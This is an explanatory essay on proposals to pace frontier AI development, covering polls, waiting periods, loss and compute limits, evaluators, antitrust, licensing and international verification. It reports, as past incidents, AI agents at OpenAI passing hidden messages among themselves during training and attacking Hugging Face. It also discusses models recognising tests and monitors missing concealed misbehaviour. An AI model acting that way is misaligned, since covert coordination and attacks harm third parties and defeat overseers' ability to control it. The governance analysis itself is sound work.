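Most Americans prefer caution even when a pollster mentions China. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in 2023 the AI Policy Institute showed 1,118 people five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China, and a majority rejected each one. In another of the institute's polls, cited in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, 65% wanted American companies to pace development even if China did not agree to do so. The institute campaigns for tighter rules, but Fox News found a similar preference.

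People seem to give more weight to AI's possible benefits and the rivalry with China when the alternative is stopping altogether. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, but they still wanted to slow down. These wishes are compatible only if China slows down too or the United States has a long enough lead to give some of it up.

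A pause is more popular when people hear that it would end once AI was safe. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. If nobody ever proved this, the pause could become the permanent stop that few people in the CBS poll wanted. Comparing separate polls mixes the effect of wording with differences in dates, samples and answer options, so the best way to measure that effect would be to split one sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

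Concern about jobs also makes the results harder to interpret. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Some people who say AI is moving too fast may therefore be worried about their income rather than loss of control. Delaying the next model would do little for them, because employers could still replace staff with current models.

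### Opinion outside the United States

Pollsters elsewhere have asked about pace less often. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than people, *Time* reported. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Britain and five members of the European Union, but the survey asked about military AI and general attitudes to the technology.

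The best-known evidence on Chinese public opinion is about AI's benefits rather than the pace of its development. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 83% of Chinese respondents in an Ipsos survey thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. People who like AI products can still want slower development, and Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes.

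In an online poll of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026, 59% called fears of AI escaping human control justified and 31% called them exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

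The most widely supported petition, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, calls for much more than the employees did. It proposes a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

More than 700 people, including Prince Harry, had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence by the day of its launch, 22 October 2025, according to Space Daily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The number soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, and political opponents such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon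 and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss a ban as the idea of one party or profession, though it doesn't show how common the view is.

Both conditions depend on opinion, so someone would have to measure it before lifting the ban. AI Impacts' question about pace is a poor test of scientific consensus because it does not cover whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. The statement also does not specify which country's public has to agree. The Ipsos figures suggest that the Chinese and American publics might give different answers.

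## Ways to set and measure a speed limit

Public support and scientific consensus are hard to measure, so most proposals for a speed limit use things developers already record, such as dates, prediction error, computing power and test results. A good limit would track danger, mean the same thing at rival companies and be hard to evade.

### Waiting periods

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps developers from immediately using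 a new model to build its successor, and he wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose that a developer needs 120 days to build each generation of models and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, which means 10% fewer generations a year. A 60-day wait means a third fewer and a 90-day wait 43% fewer. The same waits have a much bigger effect if research speeds up, as this table of generations per year shows:

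| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A waiting period therefore slows developers only a little at today's speed, but a great deal in the runaway case that Amodei wants to prevent. If Hammond's forecast of a new frontier model every day came true, a 60-day wait would cut the number of generations from 365 a year to six.

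The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 25% faster, 14 days of work with the old one achieve as much as 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait delays research by only 2.8 days. On a 120-day cycle, this delay would produce about 2% fewer generations a year. A 60-day wait would produce 9% fewer, and a 90-day wait 13% fewer. Part of the wait may also overlap with safety tests that would have kept the model out of use anyway. The wait has a larger effect when each new model speeds up research by a larger amount.

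A waiting period gives people time to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't measure danger, since it is the same length for every model. Two weeks may not be enough. In 2026, about nine weeks passed between the first messages that OpenAI's agents left each other during training and the day the company traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. A 14-day wait would have ended long before that day, while a 90-day wait would still have been in effect.

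Rivals can easily compare waits measured in days, but they may count the days differently. A developer could release many small updates and claim that none of them advances the frontier. It could use partly trained copies of a model for research before training ends and the wait begins, or train an older model on the new one's answers and use that for research instead. Anthropic's exemption for safety work creates another loophole. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides what counts as safety work, and the distinction is often unclear. For example, developers use reinforcement learning to train a model both to behave well and to solve harder problems, so a better method for improving behavior may also improve problem-solving.

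### Common limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's common limits would instead apply to the model itself. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the pretraining loss. If a model is given the words "I really like" and assigns a 40% probability to the actual next word, "chocolate", its loss on that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The log-perplexity is the average of these losses over every token in the test text.

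Small differences in this average can go with large differences in ability. The last column below gives each loss as a typical probability (the geometric mean, e^−loss).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
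| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at losses below 0.8. He doesn't know what will emerge near 0.7 and warns that developers may not be testing for it. The milestone that developers must reach before passing the first limit might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, since he expects current ways of auditing alignment to become less reliable. Once developers reached that milestone, they would agree on the next limit.

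OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be, but the choice could soon matter. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier rate, the same drop would have taken 2.7 years.

Loss has advantages as a basis for a limit. Developers can follow it during training and stop before they reach the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. The limit also applies whether people or AI systems found the improvements that lowered the loss. Models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, but loss can keep falling for a long time.

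#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time like OpenAI's, and said he was eager to work on shared measures for pacing. His stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them. He stresses that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The two companies agree that developers should publish loss, but Anthropic is more doubtful about using it to set a limit.

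#### Comparing one company's loss with another's

A model's loss per token depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first company's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss is 1,200 / 1,300 = 0.92 per token. If the second company's cuts it into 1,600, its model's loss is 0.75. If the limit barred losses below 0.80 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could carry on, although neither model is better.

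David Manheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that it is easy. If the text has 5,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.24 per character. Manheim's complaint is more about diplomacy, since a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its rival to explain why the rule must change to be fair.

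Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which other companies don't normally have, and a model trained on similar code will do better on it. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, 2026) uses test questions instead of loss to compare models trained on different data. OpenAI says its measure is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on. A shared set of new texts of many kinds would help, but companies would still have to agree on the mixture. Direct comparison is possible when companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819.

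#### Does loss track danger?

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but was far more capable because of reasoning and reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would hardly have slowed OpenAI in those years.

Even within pretraining, a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity won't always be the most accurate. Suppose one model ranks the correct token first 80% of the time, giving it a probability of 60%, and gives the correct token 30% the rest of the time. Its loss is 0.65. Another model ranks the correct token first 90% of the time, giving it a probability of 99%, but gives the correct token only 0.1% the rest of the time. Its loss is higher, at 0.70, because it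 is overconfident when it is wrong, and this kind of overconfidence can hide an increase in accuracy.

Loss also can't fall below a certain floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and so would a fall from 0.70 to 0.65. Evenly spaced limits would therefore permit a larger leap each time, a problem Pachocki acknowledges. Regulators would need to put later limits closer together without knowing by how much.

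#### How developers could evade a loss limit

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look high. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could easily raise its model's loss while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. It might leave out data that resembles the test text and teach it to the model later. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be easy. Keeping the test text secret would make sabotage harder.

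A developer could also stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, or stop pretraining just above the limit and continue it under another name. OpenAI concedes that new methods can blur the line between stages of training. An agreement would therefore have to cover any training that makes a model more capable, whatever the company calls it.

### Limits on computing power

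California's law already covers models based on computing power, but it doesn't limit how much developers can use. A cap could apply to one training run or to all of a developer's research. Developers know roughly how much computing a run needs before they start, and they can compare operation counts more easily than models' losses.

But computing power is only an input, and developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. In small experiments with public methods, Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made computing power 12 times as effective, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. If the two gains multiply, computing power became about 44 times as effective over that period, an improvement of nearly 90% a year. A regulator would then have to cut the cap almost in half every year to keep capability constant. Their largest runs used about a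 ten-millionth of the computing in California's threshold, so the rate for frontier models may be quite different.

A cap on training also misses the computing a model uses afterwards, when it reasons through a problem. Nicholas Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that larger pretraining runs are what make models more capable. Pretraining seemed to be stalling when he wrote. OpenAI's 2026 figures contradict that, but his point about reasoning still applies. A developer could train within the cap and then let thousands of copies of the model think for longer.

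Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on computing power to Pachocki's proposal because a cap could slow research itself. A limit on models alone lets an overhang of unused methods build up. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a cap that covers experiments would slow that build-up. It would also slow safety research unless that work had its own allowance of computing power.

Giving up computing power may shrink a developer's lead less than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If the effective size of the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a developer that gives up half its computing loses six months, provided growth then continues at the same rate. That is nearly all of the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months.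 But ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too.

### Limits on tested capabilities

Developers can also set limits based on what a model can do. Safety frameworks work this way, and Amodei's fifth principle for legislation appears to take a similar approach. Common Dreams describes the principle as a set of safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

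Tests of particular abilities track known dangers better than loss or computing power can. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model would help an attacker. But such trials are slow and expensive, and they can cover only abilities that someone has thought to test.

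General scores cover more abilities, but they have no natural unit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. The size of each step depends on assumptions in the statistical model. This is a problem for limits on how much capability may grow each year, such as the one OpenAI suggested in 2023, because a five-point rise might be a much larger advance at one level than at another.

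Rival developers may put different amounts of effort into the same test. A model usually scores higher with better tools, clearer instructions and more time, so a developer that wants to stay under a limit can withhold them. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. By the time a test shows that a model has crossed the limit, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or use it in secret.

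### Limits on automated research

Limits based on pretraining loss or general test scores are indirect ways to prevent runaway self-improvement. A direct way would be to limit how much AI research AI systems do. Developers might have to keep people in charge of a minimum share of projects, for example, or keep AI out of certain decisions.

Nobody can yet measure the pace of AI development well enough to enforce a numerical limit. Anthropic estimates the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI counts how long its agents run, and the two figures can't be converted into each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence its assessors saw had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly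 how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a problem for any limit of this kind, because disclosing the evidence needed to set it might speed up the race.

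The share of research that AI does may also be the wrong quantity to limit. The flood of pretraining advances that Pachocki thinks possible could come from AI's work on just one part of development. If AI did 5% of a company's research but found a method that made training ten times as efficient, a 25% limit would not have prevented that gain. Companies could also evade the limit by having a person approve every step without understanding it. A waiting period avoids most of this measurement problem because it applies to the new model as a whole, however much research the model would do.

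### Combining limits, and lifting them

Several limits together would be harder to evade than any one alone. A developer that deliberately raised its model's loss would still have to hide the model's abilities from testers, and one that replaced pretraining with reinforcement learning might still reach a cap on computing power. The companies seem to accept this in principle. OpenAI wants thresholds based on perplexity "alongside other evaluations", according to NDTV Profit, and Amodei wants both waiting periods and safety thresholds. However, a developer under several limits has to stop at the strictest one, so a badly chosen limit could hold up harmless work.

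Any limit on capability also needs a rule for when developers may pass it. OpenAI thinks the first such rule should concern how well people can monitor a model. Assessors could plant known misbehaviour and require a monitor to catch, say, 99 cases in 100, but the result might not carry over to a model that hides its misbehaviour better. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a common limit will turn into a long pause, or developers will lift it without good evidence because they are losing money. A waiting period with a fixed end date is easier for companies to accept, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned enough.

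Developers outside the agreement would keep going. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals and open-weight developers will accept a cap on loss. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If the leading companies stopped at a common limit and the others didn't, they might have only about four months to reach the safety milestone before another developer passed the limit.

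## Ways to check and enforce a limit

A developer that stops at a common limit needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. The weakest way to check and enforce the limit is to rely on outsiders whom each company invites in, and the strongest is for one state to threaten another.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. An evaluator working inside the company could see, for example, whether researchers were using a new model during its waiting period.

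Anthropic said in September it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and on 15 October it announced a closer arrangement with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

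Altman had pledged employee-level access too. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe:

| Assessor | Task or length | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment assessment | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
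| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI | OpenAI may withhold information and selects the staff whom assessors can interview |
| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs from inside the model | "Deep access", which nobody has defined |

A critic told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, which would discourage anyone who wanted to give a warning. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the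 relationships (NPR). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's pledge.

Evaluators can find real problems even with limited access. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. But a small team can't check everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform in August, or about 5,000 for each of the six METR evaluators.

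The companies also choose their evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised in September that there would be no editorial control. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions, and its talks with some evaluators had progressed within days. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research*). It therefore depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report need not invite it back.

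There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a second group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

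Anthropic itself uses bank supervision as a comparison, and bank supervision shows that access isn't enough to enforce a limit either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR can only publish what it finds.

### Agreements between companies

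Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a scheme in which one developer's dangerous discovery stops the others as well:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
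3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which should perhaps be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A developer that fails a test loses less under this scheme than if it paused alone, because its rivals stop too, so it has less reason to hide the result. However, the rivals lose out because of another developer's model, and they will argue about which of their own models are "similar", which Alaga and Schuett do not define.

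Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to enforce the scheme. The weakest relies on public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract with penalties, but a developer could choose to pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, which they think is the most promising, a single auditor tests every developer's models, tells the other developers when a model fails and decides when work may resume. They doubt that companies would readily give an auditor so much power. If each company had its own auditor, a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. The fourth version makes the scheme a legal requirement and puts a regulator in charge.

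#### Why a pact might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pact between AI developers to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the pact did nothing else, it would probably be illegal per se, meaning the court would not weigh its benefits. If the restriction were part of a legitimate joint project, the court would apply the "rule of reason" and compare the benefits with the harm to competition. Companies that fund safety research together and set their own timetables therefore face much less legal risk than companies that agree to slow down.

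A safety motive may not protect a pacing pact from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pacing pact would also limit technical development, though of a risky technology rather than a protective one.

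Four American consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs would have to show an agreement, because companies that slow down independently break no rule. Irving's conditional pause is less clearly safe legally. The Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over mere invitations to collude, as it did against the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010, and "we will stop if you do" could sound like such an invitation.

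Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of what a pact would need. Companies may lobby together for a law that limits all of them. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages, but it doesn't generally cover promises to refrain from other research, which is the point of a pacing pact. The Defense Production Act is a closer model. In 2020 the government used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision during the pandemic.

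*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers can discuss joint limits on pace. An informal promise from the Justice Department not to sue would not be enough, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. A safe harbour would need an act of Congress that named the permitted conduct, such as a common waiting period, and excluded prices, customers and wages. Developers would find it harder to use the talks as cover for a cartel if officials attended, the text of any agreement were public and any developer could join. An expiry date would force Congress to check whether the exemption had helped.

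The request for an antitrust waiver has little support in Washington so far. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls Amodei's request narrow and reports fears among lawmakers and smaller firms that it would strengthen the largest companies. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

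### Licences, audits and liability

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pact. The strongest form of such a law requires developers to get a licence, which the regulator can refuse. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several milder designs considered in Washington that month. The administration discussed a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. One Senate bill would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, and a House bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

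Blocking a model's release comes too late to prevent some dangers. About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran a model that OpenAI had never released, according to Holland & Knight. A regulator could instead require a licence before training, but nobody can tell at that stage what a model will be able to do. A workable licence might therefore depend on the developer's security and monitoring, with fixed points during training at which the regulator could order a stop.

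Audits require less foresight. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have made large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have checked each company against its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. An incident could also easily begin and end between two audits, since OpenAI's agents went from their first messages to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day would have cost Anthropic about 1% of its revenue for each violation, based on its revenue of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. A company in a close race might choose to pay that.

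The later FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of outside review by "independent verification organizations". As of September, it had not yet had a committee hearing (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Liability can enforce a limit without inspectors, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so it might take precautions only in proportion to that share. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed correcting this by awarding punitive damages for smaller incidents that reveal a larger risk. If, for illustration, 100 warning incidents occurred for every such catastrophe, an extra $100 billion in damages for each incident would make the company face the full expected cost in advance. But a jury would have to estimate that ratio, which nobody knows.

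Every form of legal control is vulnerable to regulatory capture, because a regulator that depends on companies to explain their technology may come to share their view of the risk. The June draft would have given the federal testing centre $300 million over three years, about ten times its present annual budget, which would have let it hire more experts of its own. Politicians can also misuse licences. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and lifted them in the summer. The government can therefore already hold back a particular company's models. A licensing law would strengthen that power, so it would need to include a right of appeal.

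### International verification

American audits and courts cannot establish what a laboratory in China is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Five need little or no help from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, monitoring of energy use, customs data, financial intelligence, and whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers, which need the country's permission. The other two track where chips are and report what they do, which requires rules about the hardware itself.

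Each method has a counter. A government can build underground, generate its own electricity, buy chips through shell companies or frighten its staff into silence. How much it could hide depends mainly on the number of chips. This table assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, cooling included:

| Hidden chips | Operations in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|
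| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 22 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 8,000 | 1 × 10^26 | 11 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 140 megawatts |

Satellites and power records should pick up the largest of these clusters, but they could easily miss the one with 1,000 chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Even 8,000 chips, enough to reach California's threshold in a year, use no more electricity than a medium-sized factory. Counting chips as they leave the manufacturers works at smaller scales, since very few factories can make the best ones. But if inspectors could account for 99% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 would be enough to pass California's threshold within a year.

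Inspectors also need to check what declared chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protected whistleblowing. A monitoring device could record some of the data passing between chips. The developer would declare what it had computed, and inspectors would rerun random samples of that work in a secure room and compare the results with the recorded data.

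Sampling catches large violations far better than small ones. If 1% of the work is forbidden and inspectors check 300 random samples, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden piece. If only 0.1% is forbidden, the chance falls to 26%. Using several layers of checks makes detection much more likely. A violation with an even chance of escaping each of six independent checks would escape all six less than 2% of the time. Real layers are less independent, because a government that cheats will try to defeat all of them at once. Baker and co-authors also say that much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

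The governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. This limit helps enforce the ban because 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would do it in a month, so the treaty depends on finding sites that satellites may miss.

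More efficient training would weaken it further. If developers learned to get the same result with a tenth of the computing, 16 unmonitored chips could do in six months what once took them five years. At the rate of improvement that Patel and Han's experiments imply, developers would reach that tenfold gain in a little under four years. The limits would then have to be lowered, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Research into efficiency is easy to hide because it can start small. A single H100 could finish the largest of Patel and Han's training runs in about seven hours.

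The MIRI draft treaty also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Enforcing this ban means monitoring people as well as machines, which includes tracking and interviewing leading researchers, and it also means protecting those who report violations. The ban would severely restrict science, including ideas that researchers can carry in their heads. Scher and his co-authors think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

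### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections might still restrain each other through fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could hack the project to spoil its training runs, attack the power supply, or bomb the data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the great powers are already in this position.

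This method needs no treaty and leaves enforcement to whichever state feels threatened. But the comparison with nuclear weapons fails in one important respect, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while AI capability grows by degrees and a state would have to choose when to strike first. If Washington and Beijing set different thresholds for striking, one could cross the other's without knowing it. They could announce their thresholds in advance, but each would gain by choosing one that only its rival was likely to cross.

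If progress is hidden, a state may instead fail to act when it meant to. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that spies who watch data centres may miss an advance in algorithms. As AI research speeds up, a government has less time to notice an advance, confirm it and decide how to respond. Bombing a data centre also can't remove an idea or a copy of a model's weights stored elsewhere.

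Past sabotage has delayed programmes more often than it has ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States do, and either might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. A government that feared this might hold back, and its threat of sabotage would then deter nobody.

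Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. They also favour more transparency between rivals. Inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely, but states that trusted each other enough to allow inspections would have less need for sabotage.
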